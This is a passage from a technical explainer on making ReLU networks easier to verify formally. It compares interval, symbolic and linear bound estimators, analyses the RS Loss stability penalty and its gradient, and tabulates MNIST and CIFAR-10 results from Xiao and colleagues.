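For the second layer, split W₂ into two matrices. A keeps the weights on first-layer neurons that the bounds prove active, and N keeps the rest. Since the active neurons' outputs equal W₁x + b₁, the second layer's pre-activation is:

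z₂ = N h₁ + (A W₁)x + A b₁ + b₂

The improved method still bounds N h₁ from the first layer's intervals, but it bounds (A W₁)x directly from the pixel limits. Multiplying A by W₁ first lets opposite effects of the same pixel cancel before the method computes the worst case.

The paper's worked example has one input z in [0, 1], two hidden neurons with pre-activations z + 2 and −z + 2, and an output that adds them. The hidden ranges are [2, 3] and [1, 2], so naive interval arithmetic puts the output in [3, 5]. The output can't reach 3, because that would require z = 0 in the first neuron and z = 1 in the second. Both hidden neurons are always active, so the output is always (z + 2) + (−z + 2) = 4. In the formula, A W₁ is 1 − 1 = 0 and A b₁ is 2 + 2 = 4, so both improved bounds are 4.

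The same substitution can continue back through earlier layers wherever neurons are active. Bounding layer k this way takes a number of matrix products proportional to k, so bounding every layer of a d-layer network takes on the order of d² products. Unstable neurons stop the substitution because their output is z for some inputs in the ball and zero for others.

The improved method uses much more memory than naive arithmetic, which stores two numbers per neuron, or 9,608 for each image in the smaller MNIST network. The matrix A depends on which neurons are active for a given image, so every image in a batch requires its own product A W₁. For the second layer of that network, the product has 1,568 rows and 784 columns, or about 1.2 million entries if written out in full. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used batches of 128 images with naive arithmetic but only 16 with the improved method.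 They used naive arithmetic for their larger networks, which have six hidden layers, because the improved method required too much memory.

### Estimated counts and the verifier's count

Xiao and colleagues compared the number of neurons each method labelled unstable with the number MIPVerify found, using MNIST networks trained with and without the stability penalty. The three counts were identical in the first layer. In the second, naive arithmetic overstated MIPVerify's count by at most 1.7%. The counts differed mainly in the third layer, which has 100 neurons. The table gives the average number of unstable neurons in that layer per test image.

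| Radius ε | Training | Verifier | Improved arithmetic | Naive arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No stability penalty | 31.73 | 43.40 | 69.96 |
| 0.1 | With penalty | 14.67 | 18.97 | 33.51 |
| 0.2 | No stability penalty | 37.92 | 48.88 | 69.75 |
| 0.2 | With penalty | 24.05 | 28.40 | 40.47 |
| 0.3 | No stability penalty | 40.74 | 46.00 | 48.27 |
| 0.3 | With penalty | 28.64 | 31.19 | 32.13 |

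For the penalised network at radius 0.1, improved arithmetic overstated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by 29% and naive arithmetic by 128%. More than half of the neurons that naive arithmetic labelled unstable were therefore stable. The verifier, MIPVerify, computed its counts with linear-programming bounds, which can also be loose, so the true counts may be even lower than the ones Xiao and colleagues call exact.

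Even the naive count tracks progress well on a network this shallow. Over all three layers, the penalty reduced the verifier's count at radius 0.1 from 278.2 to 101.0, the improved count from 290.5 to 105.4, and the naive count from 319.5 to 120.5, a fall of 62–64% in each case.

However, training on naive bounds gave worse results on MNIST than training on improved bounds. The verifier counted 158.3 unstable neurons at radius 0.1, 217.2 at 0.2 and 179.0 at 0.3 after training on naive bounds, compared with 101.0, 108.4 and 101.5 after training on improved bounds. At the two larger radii, the networks trained on naive bounds had more unstable neurons than the networks trained with no stability penalty, which had 198.3 and 160.9. They were also slightly less accurate than those trained on improved bounds.

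The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. At a radius of 2/255, training on naive bounds left 170.1 unstable neurons and training on improved bounds left 234.3. At 8/255 the order reversed, with 277.8 for naive bounds and 54.2 for improved bounds. At both radii the network with fewer unstable neurons was less accurate, so the difference may reflect how strongly the penalty acted on each network as well as how tight the bounds were.

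### Symbolic and linear bounds

Other estimators track how neurons depend on the input. Symbolic interval propagation stores each pre-activation's bounds as linear formulas of the input pixels, so shared terms can cancel. When it reaches an unstable neuron, it discards the formula and keeps only the range [0, u]. Like improved interval arithmetic, it then cannot use cancellation to tighten bounds across that neuron.

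In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) keep a formula for unstable neurons as well. They bound the output between two parallel lines, uz/(u − l) below and u(z − l)/(u − l) above. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. Each line is off by at most the triangle's maximum error, which is 0.75 for l = −1 and u = 3, while the range [0, u] can be off by u, which is 3 here. On average, the two lines removed 59.64% more of the overestimation than symbolic intervals did.

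CROWN, which alpha-beta-CROWN builds on, uses the same upper line but allows a different slope for the lower one. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that any line y = αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. CROWN needs ranges for the earlier neurons before it can draw these lines and substitute them backwards. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes taking these ranges from interval arithmetic.

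CROWN chooses each slope by a simple rule. An optimised version adjusts the slopes with gradient steps to make the bound as tight as possible. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time.

The neuron with pre-activation 2.5 − y₁ − y₂ from the previous section shows how the methods differ. Its inputs y₁ and y₂ come from two unstable neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1].

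| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Naive or improved interval arithmetic | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Symbolic intervals | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Two parallel lines | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| CROWN-style lines, optimised slopes | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear programming | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Full MILP (exact) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The parallel lines improve the lower bound but worsen the upper one, because the lower line allows y₁ and y₂ to be negative. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also warns that the resulting range may extend outside [0, u]. Setting both slopes to zero restores the upper bound of 2.5. Only the full MILP proves this neuron stable, so a penalty based on any of the other bounds would treat it as unstable.

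Linear bounds are practical in training because software can differentiate them. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) released auto_LiRPA, a library that derives these bounds automatically for PyTorch networks, whereas earlier researchers had worked out the formulas by hand for each type of network. Auto_LiRPA can carry linear bounds forwards from the input or backwards from the output. Xu, Shi and colleagues warn that interval bounds can be loose enough to make training unstable, but that optimising linear bounds typically takes much more computation.

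In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) measured how much several estimators slow training when combined with the penalty of Xiao and colleagues. On a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, auto_LiRPA with optimised slopes made training more than five times slower. On a convolutional network, auto_LiRPA was too slow to use, with or without optimised slopes. Most of the other estimators, including naive and symbolic intervals, added almost nothing to the training time.

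### Sampling from the data or the ball

The two estimators in that study that need the least computation do not produce guaranteed bounds. One uses the pre-activations that training has already computed for the images in the batch. The other samples points from the ball around each image and runs them through the network.

The batch estimator computes each neuron's range across different unperturbed images, whereas stability depends on the neuron's range over perturbations of a single image. A neuron that is always on near one digit and always off near another would therefore appear unstable, although a verifier would not need to split it for either. The estimator can also miss a neuron that has the same sign on every image in the batch but changes sign within the perturbation ball around one of them.

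Sampling points from the ball directly tests whether a neuron changes sign there, but it can miss rare sign changes. If the example neuron's constant were 1.9 instead of 2.5, its true range would be [−0.1, 1.9], so it would be unstable. Its value would be negative on only about 2.6% of the input square, so ten random points would all miss that region about 77% of the time.

Random sampling underestimates a neuron's range much more when the neuron has many inputs. Suppose a first-layer neuron is connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image with equal weights w. If every pixel changes by ε in the worst direction, the pre-activation changes by 784wε. If the changes are instead independent and uniformly random between -ε and ε, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation is only about 16wε. Nearly all samples therefore fall within three standard deviations, which is about 6% of the maximum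 change. Interval arithmetic finds this neuron's full range exactly with one sum. Wang and colleagues similarly note that random sampling may need an enormous amount of data to produce tight bounds.

A directed search works better than sampling random points. Liu and colleagues use gradient steps, as in a PGD attack, to look for a point in the ball where the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on the original image. Their method needs no bounds, but it can miss a sign change.

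### Choosing an estimator

Sound bounds are guaranteed to enclose every possible value, so the estimated number of unstable neurons is never lower than the true number. Reducing the estimate therefore lowers the maximum possible true number, which is why Xiao and colleagues accept loose bounds. However, the penalty also acts on some neurons that are already stable, which restricts the network unnecessarily.

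That extra pressure may have some benefit, because MIPVerify can skip the linear programs for any neuron that interval arithmetic proves stable. At radius 0.1, the penalty reduced the average time for computing bounds and building the MILP from 9.61 to 4.98 seconds. Faster bounding could be part of the reason, although Xiao and colleagues do not separate it from other causes.

Estimating neuron bounds from a batch of samples cannot lead to a false proof, because the verifier computes its own sound bounds after training. But the estimate can miss unstable neurons, so the penalty does not act on them and the verifier has to split them. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues still found that the batch estimator was among the three that worked best with the penalty, along with naive and symbolic intervals, so the bounds used in training do not have to be sound to be useful.

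Depth also affects the choice of interval method. With no loss of accuracy, naive intervals greatly increased the number of stable neurons in the network with two hidden layers, and symbolic intervals produced a larger increase in a network with six. This is consistent with interval widths compounding across layers, but two networks are too few to establish a rule.

A poor method of estimating bounds produces a gap between the number of unstable neurons estimated in training and the number the verifier finds. If the training count is much higher, the bounds are too loose and the penalty is acting on stable neurons, while a much lower count means the estimator is missing unstable ones. The two counts must use the same images and perturbation radius, since both affect stability. The comparison needs only the verifier's bounds, not its search, so an engineer can check a few hundred images before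 running full verification.

A small gap does not mean that the penalty has worked. Liu and colleagues used the penalty of Xiao and colleagues to train an MNIST network of 48,064 neurons at radius 0.3, and the share of stable neurons at that radius rounded to 0.0%. Interval bounds are usually looser than a modern verifier's, so they would probably have labelled almost every neuron unstable during training too. Yet when Xiao and colleagues trained a network with the same layout for the same radius, using naive bounds, the verifier found only 251.2 unstable neurons on average. Liu and colleagues report using the original paper's settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The original training also penalised large weights and removed small ones, which narrows interval bounds, and a difference in those steps could explain it.

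## The RS Loss penalty and its gradient

Xiao and colleagues designed RS Loss (RS stands for ReLU stability) as a penalty that is high for unstable neurons, low for stable ones, and smooth enough for gradient descent to reduce. Training computes it from a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation.

### From a sign test to a smooth penalty

A neuron is stable if its bounds l and u have the same sign. The product sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives the penalty as the negative of this product, summed over all neurons. The sum equals the number of unstable neurons minus the number of stable ones, so minimising it would minimise the number of unstable neurons.

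Gradient descent cannot minimise this penalty, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. If a neuron's bounds are −0.5 and 2, raising the lower bound to −0.4 brings the neuron closer to stability, but the penalty stays at 1. Its derivative is therefore zero, so the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient step. The penalty changes only when a bound crosses zero, where the derivative does not exist.

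A smooth version follows in two steps. Since sign(u)·sign(l) equals sign(u·l), only the product of the bounds matters. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, can then replace the sign function, because it also runs from −1 to 1 but rises smoothly. This gives −tanh(u·l). Xiao and colleagues also add 1 to the product:

F(l, u) = −tanh(1 + u·l)

The penalty is close to 1 for a very unstable neuron and close to −1 for a very stable one. It is 0 when u·l = −1 and about −0.76 at the edge of stability, where one bound is zero. The added 1 moves the steepest part of the curve from the edge of stability into the unstable region, at u·l = −1. The slope has magnitude 1 there, but only 0.07 at u·l = 1. Without the added 1, the magnitude would be 0.42 at both points, and the penalty would act as strongly on a stable neuron as on an unstable one with bounds of the same size.

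The signs are easy to get wrong. F is a smooth approximation of −sign(u)·sign(l), but Xiao and colleagues omit the minus sign when they describe it. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, restate the penalty as tanh(1 − l·u). This version also rises as a neuron becomes less stable, but it is steepest at u·l = 1, so it would act mainly on neurons that are already stable.

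### The training objective

With the penalty in its original form, the objective that De Palma and colleagues write out is the average, over the training images, of three terms:

max loss(x′, y) + λ·‖θ‖₁ + ρ·Σ F(lⱼ, uⱼ)

The maximum is over all images x′ in the ball around the training image, and PGD approximates it, as in ordinary adversarial training. Here θ denotes the network's weights and biases, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The last sum is over every ReLU in the network, with bounds computed for the training image.

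Xiao and colleagues gave every ReLU the same weight ρ and chose its value by trying several. They settled on 0.0001 or 0.00012 for MNIST, and on 0.001 for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.002 at 8/255. To save time on CIFAR-10, they added the penalty only during the last fifth of training.

These weights apply to a sum over neurons, whereas Tsay writes RS Loss as a mean. The smaller MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs, so a weight of 0.00012 on the sum corresponds to about 0.58 on the mean. Copying a weight from one form to the other without rescaling it would make the penalty thousands of times too weak or too strong.

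### How the gradient moves the bounds

The derivative of tanh(t) is sech²(t), which equals 1 − tanh²(t). It is 1 at t = 0 and falls quickly towards zero on both sides. By the chain rule:

∂F/∂l = −u·sech²(1 + u·l)

∂F/∂u = −l·sech²(1 + u·l)

An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, so gradient descent raises the lower bound and lowers the upper one, moving both towards zero. Each derivative is proportional to the other bound, so the bound nearer zero moves faster. At (l, u) = (−0.5, 2), lu = −1 and sech²(0) = 1, so the derivatives are −2 for the lower bound and +0.5 for the upper. If the optimiser could move the bounds directly, a step of size 0.1 would change them to (−0.3, 1.95). A few more steps would make the neuron stably active.

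| Bounds (l, u) | u·l | F | ∂F/∂l | ∂F/∂u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 3 | −0.999 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| (−0.01, 0.01) | −0.0001 | −0.762 | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| (−0.5, 2) | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (−2, 2) | −4 | 0.995 | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| (−4, 4) | −16 | 1.000 | −1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |

The neurons with bounds (−0.5, 2) and (−1, 1) have the same penalty, although the first is 0.5 from stability and the second is 1. Tsay objects to RS Loss for this reason and proposes penalising the distance from zero to the nearer bound instead.

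In practice, the optimiser changes weights and biases, and these move both bounds at once. For a first-layer neuron, the bounds are c − r and c + r, where c is the pre-activation on the unperturbed image and r is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Their product is c² − r², so:

F = −tanh(1 + c² − r²)

Training can lower the penalty by moving the centre c away from zero or by reducing the radius r. The derivatives are −2c·sech²(1 + c² − r²) for the centre and 2r·sech²(1 + c² − r²) for the radius. At (−0.5, 2), where c = 0.75 and r = 1.25, they are −1.5 and 2.5. An unstable neuron has r greater than |c|, so narrowing its range lowers the penalty faster than shifting the range by the same small amount. If the range is symmetric about zero, the derivative for the centre is zero, so the penalty does not push the neuron towards either state.

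In deeper layers, the gradient also passes back through the interval formulas, so the penalty on a third-layer neuron changes weights in the first two layers as well as the neuron's own weights.

### Very unstable neurons receive almost no gradient

At (−4, 4), the product is −16 and sech²(−15) is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so both derivatives have a magnitude of about 10⁻¹², roughly a trillionth of the larger derivative at (−0.5, 2). In the 32-bit arithmetic common in training, tanh(−15) rounds to exactly −1. Software that computes the derivative as 1 − tanh² gets exactly zero, and this neuron's penalty has no effect on the weights.

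For ranges symmetric about zero, the derivative is largest at about (−1.1, 1.1). At (−2, 2) it is only 2% of that maximum. RS Loss therefore works on neurons with moderately wide ranges, and something else must narrow wider ranges first.

In the training recipe of Xiao and colleagues, the ℓ₁ term helps keep the product of each neuron's lower and upper bounds small, because smaller weights give narrower ranges. They also start adversarial training at a radius of 0.01 and increase it to its full value over the first half of training. Computing the neuron bounds with the same radius schedule would keep the products small at the start.

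Saturation could also explain why Liu and colleagues ended with almost no stable neurons when they trained a large MNIST network with RS Loss at radius 0.3. If most products u·l in that network were below about −10, the computed gradient would have been zero for most neurons, however large the penalty weight ρ. A smaller starting radius, tighter bounds or smaller network weights could help.

### Shrinking a range can replace stabilising it

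F is −0.76155 at (−0.01, 0.01) and −0.76159 at the edge of stability. The neuron is still unstable, so an exact verifier needs a binary variable for it, but making it stable would lower the penalty by only 0.00004.

A network can reach this point without changing what it computes. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.01 and its outgoing weights by 100, the network's outputs stay the same, because max(0.01z, 0) = 0.01·max(z, 0). If the neuron's bounds were (−1, 1), they become (−0.01, 0.01), and its penalty falls from 0 to −0.76. This is three-quarters of the reduction that a perfectly stable neuron would bring, but the verification problem is unchanged.

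The ℓ₁ term limits this shortcut by penalising the larger outgoing weights, which is another reason to use the two terms together. However, some rescaling can still lower the total.

A low value of RS Loss is therefore weak evidence of stability. The example neuron from the first section, z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, is unstable around (0.5, 0.5), where its range is [−0.1, 0.3] and F is −0.749. It is stably active around (0.6, 0.4), where its range is [0.1, 0.5] and F is −0.782. The two values of F differ by only 0.033 on a scale from −1 to 1. Counting the neurons whose bounds have opposite signs is a better way to follow progress during training than watching the penalty.

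Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found a related problem in networks with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's pre-activation to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned factor, γ. The gradient of RS Loss reaches γ, and reducing γ shrinks the bounds without making the neuron stable. RS Loss made little difference in these networks, which Li, Chen and colleagues attribute to its interference with γ and to normalisation limiting how much the bounds can change. Their variant divides the product u·l by γ² and blocks the penalty's gradient from reaching γ, so the penalty no longer drives γ down.

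Another way to remove the dependence on scale is to penalise the slope u/(u − l) of the upper line of the triangle relaxation, which stays the same when both bounds are multiplied by the same number. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, compared a slope-based penalty with RS Loss on a CIFAR-10 network in which they had replaced some ReLUs with linear functions. With the same replacements, the slope penalty left 4.60% of neurons unstable and gave 75.37% clean accuracy, while RS Loss left 6.73% unstable and gave 77.04% clean accuracy. The difference in unstable neurons would be expected if part of RS Loss's effect goes into shrinking ranges, but the slope penalty may simply have acted more strongly in this experiment, lowering accuracy.

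### The penalty and the triangle relaxation

For an unstable neuron, the triangle relaxation has area A = u·|l|/2, so u·l = −2A. Substituting this into the penalty gives:

F = tanh(2A − 1)

The penalty rises with the area, so lowering it shrinks the triangle even if the neuron never becomes stable. Of the two equally wide ranges compared earlier, [−2, 2] has a penalty of 0.995 and [−0.1, 3.9] has a penalty of −0.544, whereas the sign test gives the same result for both. Li, Chen and colleagues measure a neuron's instability by −l·u, which is twice the area and, for a given width, is largest when the range is centred on zero.

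RS Loss can therefore reduce both the extra splits and the loose bounds that unstable neurons create. Xiao and colleagues also expect the penalty to help incomplete verifiers, because unstable neurons cause most of the error in these verifiers' relaxations.

Both weaknesses of the penalty also affect the relaxation. When a network shrinks a range by rescaling, the triangle's area falls but later bounds stay as loose as before. In the example above, the maximum error of the relaxed output falls from 0.5 to 0.005, but outgoing weights 100 times larger restore it to 0.5 in the next layer. Because the penalty saturates, it has little effect on the largest triangles, which usually loosen the bounds most. De Palma and colleagues avoid saturation by penalising the area itself, without the tanh.

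### What perfect stability would require

If every neuron were stable on the ball of radius ε around an image, the network would be affine (linear plus a constant) on that ball. *Towards Robust Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) studies the radius of the largest ball around a point on which a piecewise-linear network's derivatives provably stay the same. If every neuron were stable around every image, that radius would be at least ε at each one.

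The network is affine on each ball, so if the balls around two images overlap, the two affine functions agree on the overlap. Affine functions that agree on a region of full dimension are identical, so the network computes the same function on both balls and, by the same argument, along any chain of overlapping balls. If such chains connected the whole dataset, a perfectly stable network would be no more expressive on it than a linear classifier.

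Li, Chen and colleagues use a stronger version of this argument to explain why networks with fewer unstable neurons lose accuracy. They write that if all neurons become stable, the network becomes a linear function. But if the neurons are stable on balls around images, this follows only if the balls connect.

In the maximum norm, two balls of radius ε overlap when their centres are less than 2ε apart, so whether they overlap depends on the data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

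| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | 0.737 | 0.212 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image | 0.812 | 0.220 |
| Balls overlap below this distance, at the largest radius Xiao and colleagues used | 0.6 (ε = 0.3) | 0.063 (ε = 8/255) |

At these radii, the balls around training images with different labels do not overlap, so no chain of overlapping balls connects two classes. Even with perfect stability, the network could therefore use a different affine function for each class.

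Overlaps between images of the same class are possible but also limited. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with random labels. About nine in ten of an image's neighbours then have a different label, so the result approximates the distance to the nearest image of any class. Among the MNIST training images, this distance averaged 0.902, with a minimum of 0.231. Because distances cannot exceed 1, that average means at most a quarter of the images can have a differently labelled neighbour within 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.476 and the minimum was 0.125, about twice the distance at which balls of radius 8/255 overlap. The measurement misses the roughly one in ten neighbours that receive the same random label, so a few closer pairs may exist.

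Balls around differently labelled images begin to overlap at larger radii. Tjeng and colleagues tested an MNIST network at a radius of 0.4, where two balls overlap if their centres are less than 0.8 apart, and at least one pair of differently labelled training images is that close. No classifier, stable or not, can be robust at both images, because it would have to give two labels to any image in the overlap. The chain argument therefore rules out separating two classes only when full robustness is already impossible.

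These distances were measured only between images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that differently labelled images may lie closer together in the underlying distribution, but infer that such pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. They also trained networks on the test images and reached almost perfect accuracy on these datasets, with and without a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 99.99% at a radius of 0.031, close to 8/255. This shows that a network can be both accurate and resistant to that attack on these images, but Yang and colleagues did not train for stability, so their networks may have many unstable neurons.

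Even if the balls are separated, an accurate, perfectly stable network may not exist. A first-layer neuron switches state at the flat surface w·x + b = 0 in the space of images. The neuron is stable everywhere only if this surface misses every ball, so |w·x + b| must be at least ε times the sum of the absolute weights for every training image x. Balls that do not overlap can still be arranged so that every flat surface between some of them cuts through others. The only neurons whose surfaces miss all 60,000 MNIST balls may be ones that carry little information about the digit.

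The penalty does not require every neuron to be stable, and the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained kept some unstable neurons at every radius. The weight ρ sets the trade-off between training loss and stability, and the best trade-off may depend on the dataset. Xiao and colleagues' method did slightly worse than certified training on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that a robust classifier may need more unstable neurons there than on MNIST.

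## Speed gained and accuracy lost in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

Xiao and colleagues presented the first tests of RS Loss at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. RS Loss made verification problems 4 to 13 times faster to solve on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. These speedups exclude the time that the verifier, MIPVerify, spends computing neuron bounds before it starts solving. The MNIST networks lost less than half a percentage point of clean accuracy, while the two CIFAR-10 networks lost 3.5 and 10.2 points.

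### The training recipe

Most of the experiments use one small layout, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by a layer of 100 neurons. It has 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST and 6,244 on CIFAR-10, where the images are larger. Xiao and colleagues add five measures, one at a time:

1. Adversarial training with PGD. The attack's radius rises linearly from 0.01 to ε over the first half of training and then stays at ε. Training takes 70 passes over the data on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10.
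2. An ℓ₁ penalty, with a penalty weight of 0.00002 on MNIST and 0.00001 on CIFAR-10. These were the highest values in their search that did not hurt test accuracy.
3. Small-weight pruning, which sets every network weight smaller than 0.001 in size to zero.
4. ReLU pruning, which removes ReLUs that rarely switch. If a neuron is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, its output becomes zero. If it is inactive on fewer than 10%, its ReLU becomes the identity.
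5. RS Loss, with a penalty weight of 0.00012 on MNIST at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, 0.0001 at 0.2, and 0.001 and 0.002 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, RS Loss is applied only during the last 50 passes. Starting it equally late on MNIST made no significant difference. The attack schedule's scale is worth checking before copying it to CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a starting radius of 0.01 is already too large, because 2/255 is about 0.008.

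Although RS Loss comes last in the comparison, it is not the last step in a training run. By default, the released code, *relu stable* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019), trains an MNIST network with the attack, the ℓ₁ penalty and RS Loss together. A separate script then post-processes the network for the verifier. The two pruning steps can follow training because they need only the trained network and the training images.

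ReLU pruning changes the network's function, and the verifier's results hold only for the pruned network. The change is small if the pruned neurons behave on new images as they did in training. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) checked this for neurons that kept one state on every training image. Only 1.2% of these neurons changed state on any test image in MNIST networks, and 0.6% in CIFAR-10 networks. The 10% threshold is less strict, but at a radius of 0.1 it lowered the MNIST network's clean accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

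### Gains before RS Loss

Much of the improvement came from the earlier measures. The table shows the number of unstable neurons and the verification times for the MNIST network at radius 0.1, both averaged over test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable neurons | Solve time | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,517.9 | 2,970.43 s | 650.93 s |
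| + ℓ₁ penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505.3 | 21.99 s | 79.13 s |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 502.7 | 11.71 s | 19.30 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278.2 | 6.43 s | 9.61 s |
| + RS Loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101.0 | 0.49 s | 4.98 s |

The four measures added to adversarial training reduced the number of unstable neurons by 1,417. The ℓ₁ penalty accounts for 1,013 of these, ReLU pruning for 225 and RS Loss for 177. But RS Loss cut the number remaining when it was applied by a factor of 2.8, almost as large as the ℓ₁ penalty's factor of 3.0.

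The solve times in the first two rows are not directly comparable because Xiao and colleagues allowed the first network an hour per image and the others 120 seconds. On the first network, 77 of the 100 images timed out, and these account for 2,772 of the 2,970 seconds in its average. Under a 120-second limit, that average would have been between 92 and 120 seconds. With the same limit for both networks, the ℓ₁ penalty therefore made solving about 4 to 5.5 times faster, compared with the factor of 135 between the reported averages.

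The ℓ₁ penalty narrows pre-activation ranges by shrinking weights, which adversarial training already encourages. In a linear network, changing every input by at most ε can change an output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so resisting the attack requires keeping that sum small.

Serra and colleagues found that an ℓ₁ penalty can make neurons stable over every possible image, a stricter condition than stability on a small ball around one image. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in 21 combinations of architecture and dataset. A moderate penalty improved accuracy in 17 of them. In 14 of those 17, the more accurate network contained neurons that they could remove without changing its output for any valid input, while networks trained without the penalty had almost none.

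Small-weight pruning nearly halved the solve time while leaving the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged. Zero weights remove terms from the solver's constraints, which makes each linear program faster to solve even if the number of cases to split stays the same. A comparison that attributes every speedup to stability would therefore be wrong.

The size of each gain also depends on the starting network. Tjeng and colleagues had tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with the same layout at the same radius, and found 546 unstable neurons, about a third as many as the 1,518 in the first row. Their verifier proved robustness for 92.8% of images, although with a time limit of 1,200 seconds. The gains from the first measures would have looked much smaller against that baseline.

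### Results with and without RS Loss

To isolate the effect of RS Loss, Xiao and colleagues compared networks trained with it in five settings with control networks that used only the other four measures. The "upper bound" column gives the share of images for which the verifier found no adversarial example, whether it proved robustness or ran out of time. True robust accuracy lies between the provable accuracy and this bound.

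| Setting | Training | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy | Upper bound | Unstable neurons | Solve time | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Control | 98.94% | 91.58% | 94.45% | 278.2 | 6.43 s | 9.61 s |
| | RS Loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 94.38% | 101.0 | 0.49 s | 4.98 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Control | 98.40% | 86.45% | 90.71% | 198.3 | 9.41 s | 7.15 s |
| | RS Loss | 98.10% | 89.79% | 89.98% | 108.4 | 1.13 s | 4.43 s |
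| MNIST, 0.3 | Control | 97.75% | 77.99% | 83.83% | 160.9 | 11.80 s | 5.14 s |
| | RS Loss | 97.33% | 80.68% | 81.70% | 101.5 | 2.78 s | 4.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Control | 64.64% | 45.53% | 50.23% | 360.0 | 21.75 s | 66.42 s |
| | RS Loss | 61.12% | 45.93% | 47.79% | 234.3 | 13.50 s | 52.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Control | 50.69% | 7.09% | 33.46% | 665.9 | 82.91 s | 73.28 s |
| | RS Loss | 40.45% | 20.27% | 22.74% | 54.2 | 22.33 s | 38.84 s |

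On MNIST, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 0.26 to 0.42 percentage points and raised provable accuracy by about 3 points at every radius. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points and provable accuracy rose by 0.4 points. Each row describes a single trained network, so the smallest differences could be partly due to chance in training.

A heavier penalty gives a larger speedup. With a weight of 0.0005, about four times the chosen value, the MNIST network at radius 0.1 had 16% as many unstable neurons as the control and was 65 times faster to verify. These ratios imply about 45 unstable neurons and a solve time of 0.1 seconds. The network lost one percentage point of clean accuracy.

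The speedups are far smaller than the reduction in the worst-case bound, because the solver was already skipping nearly all of the on-off combinations when verifying the control network. At radius 0.1, the chosen penalty made 177 neurons stable, which divides the number of combinations by 2¹⁷⁷, but the solve time fell only by a factor of 13.

The number of unstable neurons also does not reliably predict solve time from one network to another. On MNIST, the penalised networks at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 both have about 101 unstable neurons, but the network at 0.3 takes almost six times as long to solve. The penalised CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has only 54 and takes 22 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues had tested an MNIST network with the same small layout, produced by certified training, which took 0.08 seconds despite having 121 unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the total number of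 variables matters too.

The 4- to 13-fold speedups also depend on the bounds used in training. All the penalised networks in the table used improved interval arithmetic, which cancels terms through active neurons. With naive interval arithmetic, solving on MNIST was 6.7 times faster than for the control at radius 0.1, 1.1 times faster at 0.2 and 1.8 times faster at 0.3. Provable accuracy was lower than with no penalty at radius 0.2 (85.54% against 86.45%) and at 0.3 (76.70% against 77.99%).

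### Build time and timeouts

Xiao and colleagues emphasise solve time because they consider it more directly related to verification. They separately report build time, which covers bounding the neurons and writing out the constraints. The table adds the two times because a proof requires both steps. It also gives the share of images that timed out, calculated as the upper bound minus the provable accuracy.

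| Setting | Solve speedup | Speedup with build time | Timeouts, control | Timeouts, RS Loss | Control solve time due to timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 2.87% | 0.05% | 54% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 4.26% | 0.19% | 54% |
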